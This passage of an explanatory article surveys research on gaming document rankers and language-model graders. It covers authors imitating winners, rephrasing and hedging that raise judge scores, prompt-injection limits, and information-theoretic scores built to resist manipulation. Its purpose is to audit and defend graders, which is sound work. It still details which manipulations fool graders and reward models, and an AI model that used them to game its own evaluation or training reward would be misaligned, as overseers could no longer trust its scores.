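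*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) describes contests in university courses in which students edited short documents over several rounds to improve their rank for a query. The students saw the ranking after each round but didn't know the rule behind it, and good results improved their course grade.

Raifer and colleagues reported in 2017 that losing authors in such contests tend to imitate the winner. This is sensible because the winning document is the best available evidence of what the hidden rule rewards. Over several rounds, the documents become more alike and cover fewer topics. Later work found the same pattern among language models that edit documents. A summariser that reads five such pages may find the same claim in all of them, but their agreement is weak evidence for the claim if four authors copied it from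 the fifth.

Language models that rank documents also tend to favour text written by language models, according to two 2024 papers by Dai and colleagues that Nachimovsky and colleagues cite. To test whether it matters if the same model edits and ranks a document, Nachimovsky and colleagues had two models edit documents from earlier contests, then used the same two models to rank the results. They divided each change in rank by the largest change possible. For example, a move from fourth to second is two places out of a possible three, or 0.67.

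| Author | Gemma 2 ranks | Llama 3.1 ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.117 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.497 | 0.280 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.354 | 0.640 |

Each model raised documents' rankings most successfully when it also did the ranking. An author who correctly guesses which model a search engine uses can therefore rank higher by writing with that model. The comparison with students is less fair, because the students had edited their documents for a different ranking program, while the researchers tuned the models' editing settings for each ranker.

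Mixing human-written and model-written documents also made rankings slightly worse for searchers. With queries written by people, the language-model rankers' top result had an average relevance of 92.8 out of 100 when all the documents were human-written, 91.3 when all were model-written and 89.8 when the two were mixed.

### What a reader can check

The most obvious check is whether the source supports each sentence of the summary. Martinez reports that Liu and colleagues ran this check on four search assistants in 2023 and found full support for only 51.5% of sentences. But the charity's summary would pass, because the charity's report supports every sentence.

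To find the missing drop-outs, a reader needs a list of the report's claims made by someone who hasn't seen the summary. The reader marks which claims the summary includes, which it omits, and which it words more mildly. A short summary must omit most of a long report, so which claims it omits matters more than how many. Suppose the list has six favourable claims and four unfavourable ones, and the summary contains four favourable claims and no unfavourable ones. Choosing four of the ten claims at random would produce this result only 7% of the time. The reader then checks whether any omitted claim would change the conclusion.

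A second model can draw up the list, but the report's arrangement may influence it too. Questions written before anyone opens the report are harder for the charity to anticipate. The question "How many pupils started, and how many finished?" directs the model to the two numbers in the appendix, however often the report mentions the rise in scores.

A reader using a search assistant can open the cited pages and check whether they have separate evidence or repeat one another. Rephrasing the question may also bring up other sources.

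## Auditing a grader with altered copies of the same text

To test a grader before authors exploit it, an operator can change texts in a known way and grade both the originals and the altered copies. A grader that works well gives a lower score to a copy that has lost information and doesn't give a higher score to one that has only been reworded.

Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a standard audit. For each text, they subtract the original's score from the altered copy's score. They then average these differences and test whether the average could be due to chance.

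### The alterations and the texts

Six of the alterations are degradations, which should lower the score:

- replacing the text with one about a different item, such as a review of another paper
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a model fill the gaps, using only what remains
- writing a new text from limited information, such as a paper's abstract or a news story's headline and opening paragraph
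- compressing the text severely, for example to a tenth of its length
- reversing the verdict, for example from accept to reject, while keeping the structure and topic

The other six are manipulations, which should not raise it:

- rephrasing the text
- adding the same empty sentences to every text
- making its opinions more favourable
- making them less favourable
- hedging every claim
- stating every claim as strongly as possible

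Some of these manipulations change what the text claims. For example, the altered copy of a review might describe a method as groundbreaking where the original described it as "a reasonable approach." Xu and colleagues still count this as manipulation because the copy contains no new evidence for the stronger claim.

They applied the alterations to seven datasets: 300 reviews from ICLR 2026, two private collections of peer-grading reviews (534 and 165), 800 news summaries (SummEval), 50 summaries of opinions (SPACE), 320 long answers to general questions (LFQA-E) and 400 answers to medical questions (MedAESQA). For the larger datasets they used about 200 texts per test. Some alterations don't suit every kind of text (a news summary has no verdict to reverse, for example), which left 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests for each grader.

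### The paired t-test and the effect size

Suppose an operator has a model rephrase 200 essays, and the scores rise by 0.3 points on average. Some essays gain more than this and others lose points, so the individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.0. The paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error:

t = mean change / (standard deviation of the changes / √n) = 0.3 / (1.0 / √200) = 4.2.

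If rephrasing had no effect on average, a t-statistic this high would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the average change is about 0.16 to 0.44 points.

The effect size d divides the rise by the spread of the scores instead of the spread of the changes. If the essays' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 before and after rephrasing, d is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. The rise is almost certainly real but small compared with the differences between essays. With more essays, t would keep growing, while d would stay at about 0.2.

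Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the operator had graded 200 original essays and rephrased versions of 200 other essays, the differences between essays would have added noise, and the same rise of 0.3 would have given a t of only 2.0. The operator would have needed about 4.5 times as many essays to reach 4.2.

### How language-model graders respond to manipulation

On every dataset with human ratings, one of Xu and colleagues' four language-model graders agreed with people better than any other measure did. Manipulation still raised these graders' average scores significantly in 18 to 26 of the 30 tests. Each cell in the table shows the number of datasets on which a given manipulation significantly raised the score.

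| Manipulation | Datasets tested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Empty sentences added | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hedged | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| As strong as possible | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| More favourable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Less favourable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 30 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 26 |

Empty sentences rarely raised the score. Hedging raised it in all 20 tests, and stating claims as strongly as possible raised it in 19 of 20. Neither a preference for caution nor a preference for confidence can explain both results. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, however, found that hedging lowers the scores of scientific papers.

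The most likely common cause is the rewriting itself. On the larger peer-grading dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores rose by d = 0.13 whether a model hedged the reviews, exaggerated them or only rephrased them. The gain there probably came from something all three rewrites shared, such as smoother language or clearer organisation.

The counts also treat small and large effects alike, adding one to a grader's total for each. On the same dataset, the significant rises in GPT-5-mini's scores from hedging, exaggeration and rephrasing were all between 0.09 and 0.12. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, scored more favourable reviews 1.09 to 1.74 standard deviations higher, depending on the dataset. An operator would worry much more about GPT-4o-mini's result.

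### How they respond to lost information

The graders did better on degradations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to lower its average score significantly in 4 of the 37 tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 5 each, and GPT-4o-mini in 10. On two of the three review datasets, GPT-4o-mini's scores didn't fall significantly even when it received a review of a different piece of work.

The table shows the effect sizes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three of the datasets.

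| Degradation | ICLR reviews | News summaries | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a different item | −3.99 | −3.18 | −2.81 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.40 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| Same, with the gaps filled by a model | −0.28 | −0.42 | −0.39 |
| Severe compression | −0.96 | −0.79 | −1.03 |
| Verdict reversed | −0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Written from limited information | +0.05 | +0.28 | +0.69 |

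Deleting half the sentences from a review lowered its score by 1.40 standard deviations. After a model filled the gaps, the score was only 0.28 standard deviations below the original. The model had no access to the paper or the deleted sentences, so it had to guess what belonged there. Its guesses still reversed 80% of the drop. A reviewer who wrote half a review and had a model complete it would therefore lose very little with this grader.

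Texts written from limited information were the hardest case for the graders. All four failed this test on the ICLR reviews, the news summaries and both sets of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores rose most on the medical answers, where the new texts scored 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. GPT-5-mini's scores rose by 1.01.

The medical result is weak evidence against the graders, although it looks like the worst failure in the audit. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the new texts from limited information, which for this dataset was apparently the question itself. Anyone answering a question starts from the question, so this alteration may not have removed anything. The original answers were also machine-written, and if Haiku was better at medicine than the models that wrote them, its answers deserved higher scores. The audit relies on the assumption that the alteration made the text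 worse, and human ratings of both sets of answers would settle whether it did.

The news summaries raise a milder version of the same doubt, because reporters usually put the main facts in the opening paragraph. The ICLR result is more convincing, because someone who has read only the abstract can't know whether the experiments support the conclusions. Yet reviews written from the abstract alone scored about the same as reviews of the full paper (d = 0.05). On the smaller peer-grading dataset and the opinion summaries, texts written from limited information did score much lower, by 1.65 and 2.51 standard deviations.

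### What passing a test proves

A grader passes a manipulation test if the altered copies don't score significantly higher than the originals. This can happen because the manipulation doesn't work or because the audit has too few texts to detect its effect. Suppose rephrasing raises an essay's score by 0.1 points on average, with the same spread of changes as before. A one-sided test at the 5% level on 200 essays would detect this only about 41% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 620 essays.

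In a degradation test, by contrast, the grader passes only if its scores fall significantly. A small audit is less likely to find a significant change, so it makes a grader look better at resisting manipulation and worse at detecting degradation.

An operator who wants evidence of robustness can decide in advance how large a rise in score is tolerable, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Suppose the limit is 0.2 points and the average rise is 0.02. With 200 essays and a standard error of 0.07, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.07 ≈ 0.14, so the grader passes. With 50 essays, the upper end is 0.25, so the operator can't yet rule out a rise above the limit.

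Running many tests creates false alarms. If no manipulation had any effect, 30 one-sided tests at the 5% level would produce 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 significant rises on average. If the tests were independent, at least one would occur in 79% of audits. Chance can't explain 18 to 26 rises, but an operator who finds one or two should repeat those tests on new texts before rejecting the grader. The difference between 18 and 20 rises is also weak evidence of which grader is safer, especially as the tests reuse the same original texts.

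The usual correction for multiple tests is to require stronger evidence from each, here p < 0.05 / 30 = 0.0017. This makes a real rise in score harder to detect, so a grader that can be manipulated is more likely to pass. An operator who most wants to avoid missing a weakness may prefer to accept some false alarms and retest.

Some authors can also gain from rephrasing even when the average score doesn't change. If rephrasing raises half of the scores by one point and lowers the other half by the same amount, the average change is zero and the grader passes. But authors who can compare the two scores before submitting would submit the higher-scoring version, so half of them would gain a point.

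### A score that never changes

A grader that gives every text a 7 passes all manipulation tests, because nothing an author writes can raise its score, but it fails all degradation tests, because damaging a text doesn't lower its score. An audit therefore has to include both kinds of test. In Xu and colleagues' audit, one score based on the information shared with a reference passed all 30 manipulation tests but failed 15 of the 37 degradation tests.

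*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines S as the share of harmless edits after which a grader keeps its verdict, and R as the share of meaningful edits after which it changes its verdict. The paper proves that any combination of the two values is possible, so an operator can't infer R from a high S. Averaging them doesn't help either, because a grader that never changes its verdict (S = 1, R = 0) and one that changes it after every edit (S = 0, R = 1) would both get 0.5, though both are useless.

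Chen and colleagues then measured both values for seven graders that judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators, rather than a model, decided which edits changed the correct verdict. An operator can make a grader look more sensitive by choosing a cutoff at which its verdict changes more easily, so the researchers compared the graders at cutoffs where S was at least 0.90. At those cutoffs, the graders kept their verdict after nearly all harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed it after only about a third of the edits that should have changed it (R = 0.319).

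The graders were better at detecting claims that had been widened, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", than claims that had been made more certain, such as by removing "may". Sensitivity was about 12 percentage points higher for widened claims, and it was higher for all seven graders. An author who deletes a justified "may" is therefore less likely to lose marks for overclaiming than one who extends the conclusion to new places.

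### Whether the copy changed only what it should

A model asked to write a more confident copy of a text may also correct its spelling, shorten it or tidy its structure, and the grader may respond to those changes instead. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a correction in *RATE*. They developed it for reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, but it works for any grader that returns a number.

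Their method rewrites each text twice. Suppose a hedged essay with spelling errors scores 6.0. A model rewrites it to sound confident but also corrects the spelling, and the new version scores 6.4. The 0.4-point gain combines the effects of confidence and spelling. To separate them, the model rewrites the new version to make it hedged again, and the score is 6.3. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the 0.1-point difference between them is the effect of confidence. The other 0.3 points came from the spelling.

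Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriting model must make the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and the effect of those changes on the score must not depend on the feature being tested. The method would fail, for example, if the model lengthened texts only when adding hedges.

This correction would help with the results on hedged and exaggerated reviews. Xu and colleagues compared each rewrite with the original, so their tests measure the combined effect of the new stance and the rewriting. Comparing the rewrites with each other would isolate the effect of the stance. But the combined effect is the right one to measure for an operator who worries about authors polishing their texts with a model, because those authors benefit from both.

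The results of an audit also depend on which model writes the altered copies. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) ran the same audit with copies made by two models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3. The share of harmless edits that changed a verdict differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but the share of degradations that the graders detected differed by 7.5 points. The largest gap was on school mathematics, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 49% of Qwen's degradations and 68% of Kimi's. A low detection rate can therefore mean that the grader is insensitive or that the copies weren't much worse than the originals.

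To reduce this problem, they had a separate model check that each copy met its requirements, and they discarded the ones that failed. Xu and colleagues' software kept the original text when a rewriting request failed repeatedly, which makes effects look smaller. If 10% of the requests failed, a true rise of 0.30 points would appear as 0.27.

### Random variation between runs

Grading the unaltered text several times provides another baseline. A count of changed verdicts, unlike a paired t-test on average scores, does not account for random variation between runs, so Hassell and colleagues graded each original repeatedly before testing any alteration.

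In one audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 250 chatbot conversations from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted only changes of more than one point. When the model rescored unaltered conversations, 4.0% of the scores changed. When the researchers listed the grading criteria in a different order, 15.9% changed, so the order accounted for about 12 percentage points. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. The audit altered the grading instructions as well as the texts, which lets an operator find weaknesses unrelated to authors.

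A grader can give consistent results on repeated runs and still change its verdict after edits that preserve the meaning. When Gemma 3 4B chose between two answers to a search question, it changed fewer than 0.5% of its choices on repeated runs, but 14% to 16% after such edits. High accuracy on unaltered text also doesn't guarantee that a grader will notice when the text is made worse. On school mathematics, GPT-5.6 Luna judged about 96% of unaltered solutions correctly, but it detected only 41% or 55% of the degraded ones, depending on which model had degraded them.

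### Choosing alterations for a particular grader

Whether a change should affect the score depends on what the grader is supposed to measure. Adding a relevant detail makes a summary less concise but can improve its coverage, so a test that requires the score to stay the same would be wrong for both criteria. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) have a model read the grader's instructions and design alterations suited to that grader.

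They check that the planned alteration suits the grader's purpose, that the copy contains the planned change, and that the expected effect on the score holds for that particular text. A test is valid only if all three conditions hold. If each condition held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the tests would be valid.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared their method with *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which uses a fixed list of alterations such as paraphrasing, longer and shorter versions, and reversed meanings. Across five criteria, their method produced 108 suitable kinds of alteration and the fixed list produced 7. They also used each method to rank 11 graders of factual faithfulness. The ranking from their method correlated at 0.85 with the graders' performance on a benchmark labelled by people, and the ranking from the fixed list correlated at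 0.10. The comparison with human labels covers only faithfulness. Models also designed and checked the tests, so a mistake shared by those models could pass all three checks.

### Authors who search for a weakness

A fixed set of alterations tests only the manipulations its designers thought of. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their 12 alterations are fixed, and that an author or a training program that optimises for the score may discover new ones. They recommend future tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information. Defences against prompt injection have similarly stopped known attacks but failed against attacks designed to get around them.

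An operator who runs such a search should use separate texts for the search and the final test. Suppose a program tries 20 rewriting instructions on 200 essays, no instruction has a real effect, and each average has a standard error of 0.07 points. If the 20 results vary independently, the best instruction will still appear to raise scores by about 0.13 points by chance. Testing that instruction on 200 new essays would show an average effect of about zero. An effective instruction would keep most of its gain on the new essays.

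### Testing whether preferences depend on more than length

All of these audits require altered copies. A statistical test by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, works on ordinary texts and the verdicts a grader has already given. It tests whether the text helps predict the grader's preference once length and other recorded features are known. Formally, the null hypothesis is

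E(Y | X, Z) = E(Y | Z),

where Y is the grader's preference, Z contains the recorded features and X represents the text. X is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists.

Liu and colleagues divide the data into two halves and use one half to predict the grader's preference from the recorded features alone. In the other half, they subtract this prediction from each actual preference to get a residual. If length and the other features suggest a 50% chance that the grader prefers answer A, the residual is 0.5 when it chooses A and −0.5 when it chooses B. They then link each item to the items with the most similar texts and multiply the residuals of every linked pair. They swap the halves, repeat the procedure and combine the results.

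If the text has no further influence, the residuals of similar texts are unrelated, and positive and negative products tend to cancel out. If the grader favours certain kinds of text, similar texts tend to have residuals with the same sign, and the products are mostly positive. Apart from its sign, the test statistic is

T = Σ rᵢrⱼ / √(Σ rᵢ²rⱼ²),

where both sums run over all linked pairs. Suppose there are 100 linked pairs and every residual is 0.5 or −0.5. If the signs match in 65 pairs and differ in 35, the top of the fraction is 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 and the bottom is √(100 × 0.0625) = 2.5. T is then 3.0, which chance would exceed in either direction only about 0.3% of the time.

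To check for false alarms, the researchers simulated preferences that depended only on the recorded features of real texts. At the 5% level, their test wrongly found an influence of the text in 4.8% to 6.0% of simulations. Some competing methods did so in up to 81%. The result can depend on how the data are divided, so the researchers repeated each analysis with 200 random divisions and doubled the median p-value. Doubling the median keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level as long as each p-value is valid.

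They applied the test to 3,000 pairs of chatbot answers graded by Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an early open model. The recorded features were the lengths of the question and both answers, and which models wrote them. The combined p-value was 0.0008, so this grader's preferences depended on something in the texts other than the recorded features.

A grader that favours accurate answers and one that favours flattery could both produce that result, because an embedding reflects a text's style as well as its content. People's ratings of 3,400 replies written by crowdworkers gave a similar result (p = 0.002).

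Finding no dependence is also hard to interpret. In a third dataset, people had marked whether 1,000 mathematical solutions contained an error. These labels should depend on the solution, but the combined p-value was 0.068, perhaps because the embedding didn't represent the errors well. The test can also miss an influence that changes direction. If a grader rewards a formal tone in short answers and penalises it in long ones, similar texts of different lengths have residuals with opposite signs, and the negative products of these residuals can cancel out the positive products from other pairs.

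An operator who has human ratings of quality could use the same test to look for a style bias more directly. They would put the ratings in Z and only measures of style, such as formatting and the number of hedges, in X. A significant result would mean that style predicts the grader's scores among texts that people rated equally. However, human ratings contain random error, so texts with the same rating still differ in quality. If better writers also format their texts differently, some of this difference would look like a style bias.

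## Scores based on shared information

Graders that judge quality can reward fluent rewriting, so some researchers instead measure how much information a text gives about an independent text on the same item, such as another person's review of the same paper. If two reviewers read the paper carefully, one review helps to predict the other. Adding confident wording to the first review shouldn't improve that prediction.

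### Paying for reports that nobody can check

This idea comes from peer prediction, the study of how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can verify. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original scheme, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005.

Suppose two diners visit the same restaurant, and each reports that it was good or bad. Across many restaurants, good and bad reports are equally common, and two honest diners agree 70% of the time. When the first diner reports "good", the scheme predicts a 70% chance that the second will too. The first diner's score is the logarithm of the probability the scheme gave to the second diner's actual report.

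A diner who liked the meal can expect a payment of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61 for reporting "good" and 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.7 = −0.95 for reporting "bad". The honest report therefore has the higher expected payment, and adding a fixed sum to every payment makes the amounts positive without changing this.

The argument assumes that the second diner is honest and made an effort. The scheme also requires an estimate of how often diners agree. This is easy to get when there are only two possible reports, but infeasible for pages of free text, because almost no text occurs twice. Lu and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate how probable one text is given another.

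### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one text tells us about another. For texts X and Y, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where p(x,y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. In the restaurant example, both diners report "good" 35% of the time, but unrelated reports would do so only 25% of the time. Adding up the four combinations gives 0.12 bits. If the diners always agreed, the result would be 1 bit, and if their reports were unrelated, it would be 0.

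Now suppose the first diner reverses one report in five at random. The two diners then agree only 62% of the time, and the mutual information falls to 0.04 bits. The data-processing inequality is the general rule: if someone turns X into X′ without any new access to Y, then

I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

An author who rephrases a review, pads it or makes it more confident is processing X in this way. These changes can preserve or reduce the information the review shares with another reviewer's text, but they can't increase it, so they can't raise the score on average if it equals the mutual information. An author who rereads the paper and finds another flaw can still raise the score, because the new remark comes from the paper rather than the old review.

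The inequality doesn't guarantee that every dishonest change lowers the score. If the first diner reversed every report, the mutual information would stay at 0.12 bits, because anyone who knew about the habit could undo it. The inequality also concerns the true mutual information, which nobody can calculate for real texts, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### Predicting the reference word by word

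Lu and colleagues' Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) gives a language model the text x and scores it by log p(y|x), the log probability the model then assigns to the reference y. The model calculates this one token at a time.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, subtract the probability of the reference without the text. Their score, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM), is

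log p(y|x) − log p(y).

Suppose the reference contains a remark about a gap in the proof of a lemma. The model gives the remark a probability of one in a million without seeing a review, and one in a thousand after reading a review that mentions the same gap. In bits, GPPM's score for the remark is about −10, and GEM's is about −10 − (−20) = 10. The subtraction makes scores for different papers easier to compare, since a long or unusual reference has a low probability whatever the author writes. It doesn't affect the author's incentives, because nothing in x can change p(y).

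One review can also help predict another because both use academic phrases or repeat the abstract. To reduce the effect of style, both methods have a model summarise and rephrase the texts before scoring. A variant called GEM-S also gives the model a synopsis, such as the abstract, in both halves of the calculation, so a review that only restates the abstract adds almost no information.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues tested this with reviews written from the abstracts of 300 ICLR 2023 papers. These reviews scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than the original human reviews on GEM and 0.57 lower on GEM-S, but 0.72 higher when GPT-4o was used as an ordinary grader. GPT-4o's scores also rose when reviews were rephrased or padded with meaningless sentences, while scores on GEM and GEM-S did not rise significantly.

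It is unclear how much the rephrasing step contributes to this resistance. The published results for GEM without that step list the same three numbers for the degradations and the manipulations, which looks like a copying error.

The methods also need a model that reveals its token probabilities, and some commercial services don't provide them.

### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a method that works with any model that can answer a question. They show it two texts and ask whether both could come from the same source. Some pairs really do share a source, and others are mismatched. The score is

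true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1,

where the true-positive rate is the share of matching pairs that the model recognises, and the true-negative rate is the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects.

Suppose a reviewer writes specific reviews. The model accepts 85% of the matching pairs and rejects 80% of the mismatched ones, so the score is 0.85 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.65. Another reviewer writes vague reviews that seem to fit most papers. The model accepts 95% of the matching pairs but rejects only 30% of the mismatched ones, so the score is 0.95 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.25.

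This score estimates a different kind of mutual information, based on total variation distance:

½ Σ |p(x,y) − p(x)p(y)|.

For the two diners, each of the four combinations differs from the unrelated case by 0.1, so the total variation distance is 0.2. A simple test gives the same figure. If we guess that two reports are about the same restaurant whenever they agree, we guess correctly for 70% of matching pairs and 50% of mismatched ones, and 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2. No test can score higher than the total variation distance, and a model that makes mistakes will score lower. Robertson and Koyejo call their method TVD-MI.

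All of these methods accept an imperfect reference. ElicitationGPT (Wu and Hartline, 2024) is meant for cases with a known answer, which it compares with the text.

### How much a sample can certify

Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation partly because of a theorem that limits how much mutual information can be proven from a sample of N pairs. The theorem covers methods that make no assumptions about how texts are distributed and only count which pairs repeat. Suppose such a method computes a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct with probability 1 − δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, that lower bound is at most log M for ordinary (Shannon) mutual information and at most 1 − 1/M for total variation, where M = 2kN². Here k can be any whole number, and a larger k raises both the probability and the limits.

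Long texts hardly ever repeat. If every pair in the sample is different, counting can't distinguish the real world from one with only M possible pairs. Shannon information can't exceed log M in that smaller world, so a cautious estimate can't exceed log M either.

With 1,000 pairs and k = 20, M is 40 million and the ceiling is about 25 bits. Three shared remarks worth 10 bits each, like the one about the lemma, would exceed it. Certifying 100 bits would take about 180 trillion pairs. Total variation can't exceed 1, so its ceiling of 0.999999975 barely limits the score. A TVD-MI score of 0.65 based on 1,000 pairs of each kind has a margin of error of only about 0.03.

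GEM relies on a language model's prior training on text instead of counting repeated pairs, so the theorem's ceiling doesn't apply to it directly. The theorem is therefore a weaker argument against GEM than it seems. But because GEM relies on a model, no one can certify its estimate without trusting that model.

### Ten kinds of text

Robertson and Koyejo compared these measures on two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and one set of ICLR papers to review. For each item, GPT-4o-mini followed about 30 different instructions, which asked for faithful work, an unusual style, deliberate distortion or minimal effort. The researchers then checked whether each measure scored the faithful and unusually styled responses above the distorted and minimal-effort ones.

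TVD-MI, GPPM and a measure similar to GEM separated the groups by more than half a standard deviation in all ten domains. GPT-4o-mini, used as an ordinary grader, did so in nine domains with the source and in four without it. Without the source, it scored the distorted and low-effort reviews of ICLR papers 1.69 standard deviations higher than the others. TVD-MI also used GPT-4o-mini, so the difference in results came from the question the model was asked.

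A stricter test compared the scores of individual pairs using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a pair of faithful texts scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic text. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. TVD-MI reached 0.70 to 0.77 in nine domains, and the grader that was given the source reached 0.65 to 0.74.

On ICLR reviews, TVD-MI reached only 0.54. Its average score was 0.90 for faithful reviews and 0.89 for both low-effort reviews and reviews that misreported the results. The question is probably too easy here, because a few words about a paper's topic are enough to match two reviews of it. Reviews that misdescribed the paper's method did score lower, at 0.76.

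The researchers also made superficial changes to the texts in one domain, summaries of Reddit posts. They changed the case of every fifth character, added tags, padded the texts with a row of identical letters, or inserted short markers.

| Alteration | TVD-MI | Grader with source | Grader without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.66 | not reported |
| Changed case | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
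| Tags | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Padding | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Markers | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

TVD-MI stayed ahead throughout, but much of its lead over the grader that had the source existed before the attacks. Tags and padding hardly affected that grader. TVD-MI's raw scores also rose by 0.03 to 0.11 on average, although the alterations added no information about the posts. The alterations were fixed, and nobody searched for one that would defeat TVD-MI.

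### Checking one statement at a time

In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues describe each of these methods by four choices:

- the measure of information, either Shannon information or total variation
- the way to estimate it, either directly from probabilities or by comparing a matching reference with unrelated ones
- the unit of text, which can be a token, a statement or the whole document
- the source of the predictions, either token probabilities or a model's answers to questions

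Token probabilities only work with tokens, which leaves 12 possible combinations. GEM, TVD-MI and a version of GPPM that breaks references into statements are three of them. Xu and colleagues tried all 12. Four correlated negatively with human ratings on both peer-grading datasets, so a score based on information theory isn't necessarily useful.

The best new combination is a version of TVD-MI that works with statements. A model splits the reference into single statements, then decides whether the graded text supports each one. It does the same with references for other items. The score is the share of supported statements in the matching reference minus the average share in the others.

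Suppose another reviewer of the same paper makes ten claims. A careful review supports six of them and 5% of the claims from reviews of other papers, so it scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. A vague review supports seven, because it mentions that the experiments could be broader and the writing clearer. But it also supports half of the claims about other papers, so it scores only 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

### When the estimate is wrong

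The data-processing inequality protects the true mutual information, but authors receive an estimate. Xu and colleagues show how much protection remains. Suppose the average score is never more than ε away from the true value, for the original texts or any manipulated version of them. Then

average score of X′ ≤ I(X′;Y) + ε ≤ I(X;Y) + ε ≤ average score of X + 2ε.

If ε is 0.05, an author can gain at most 0.10 through manipulation. This limit requires the model to be accurate on any text, including texts written to confuse it, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption.

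TVD-MI and the statement-level version also limit manipulation however inaccurate the model is. No test can score above the total variation distance, so their average score can't exceed the true mutual information. A manipulated text therefore can't score above the original's true value on average. If that value is 0.60 and the original scores 0.45 because the model misses some matches, rewriting might raise the average score to 0.55, but not above 0.60.

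This also limits prompt injection. A hidden instruction to answer "yes" every time would give a true-positive rate of 1 and a true-negative rate of 0, for a score of 0. To score well, an author would need the model to answer "yes" for the matching reference and "no" for the others, as it would if the text were informative.

GEM has no such cap. If its model predicts reviews poorly, any text that shows what a review looks like may help it predict the reference. GEM doesn't compare the result with results for unrelated references. This may be why filler sentences slightly raised GEM's scores on one peer-grading dataset.

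### Resistance and agreement with people

Xu and colleagues audited three of these scores the same way they audited the language-model graders. The last four columns of the table show rank correlations with human ratings.

| Score | Manipulations that raised it | Degradations it missed | Peer grading 1 | Peer grading 2 | News summaries | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement-level | 0 of 30 | 3 of 37 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
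| TVD-MI | 0 of 30 | 15 of 37 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| GEM | 7 of 30 | 5 of 37 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5-mini as grader | 19 of 30 | 5 of 37 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The statement-level score has the best record on both kinds of test. It was the only one of the seven scores and graders in the audit to penalise every degradation of ICLR reviews, including reviews written from the abstract alone. It failed three times, always on texts written from limited information. Two of these failures were on question-answering datasets, where such texts may not have been worse. The score used Claude Haiku 4.5, and manipulation often worked on the same model when it was used as an ordinary grader with the same references.

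TVD-MI passed every manipulation test, but its scores vary so much that the audit could miss a real increase. Adding empty sentences to news summaries raised its average score by 0.12 standard deviations, which counted as a pass because the margin of error was 0.13. GEM failed a test with a rise of only 0.07 because its margin of error was smaller, at 0.05. TVD-MI also failed to penalise reversed verdicts on two of the three review datasets. A review that reverses every judgement can still be easy to match with its paper.

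Five of GEM's seven failures were on ICLR reviews. In the original GEM study, rephrasing had not raised scores on such reviews, but the new rephrasing prompt also allowed the model to reorganise them. Xu and colleagues suggest that reorganising the reviews made them easier to match with the reference.

All three scores agreed less well with people than GPT-5-mini did. For the statement-level score, the gap was small on medical answers but large on news summaries and on one set of peer grades. This may be partly because each text was compared with a single matching reference, so its score depended on what one other person happened to mention. More references would reduce this noise but cost more. With correlations of 0.20 to 0.47, the statement-level score is too imprecise to decide individual marks. It is more useful for comparing averages over many texts, or as a reward in training.

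### When the reference is not independent

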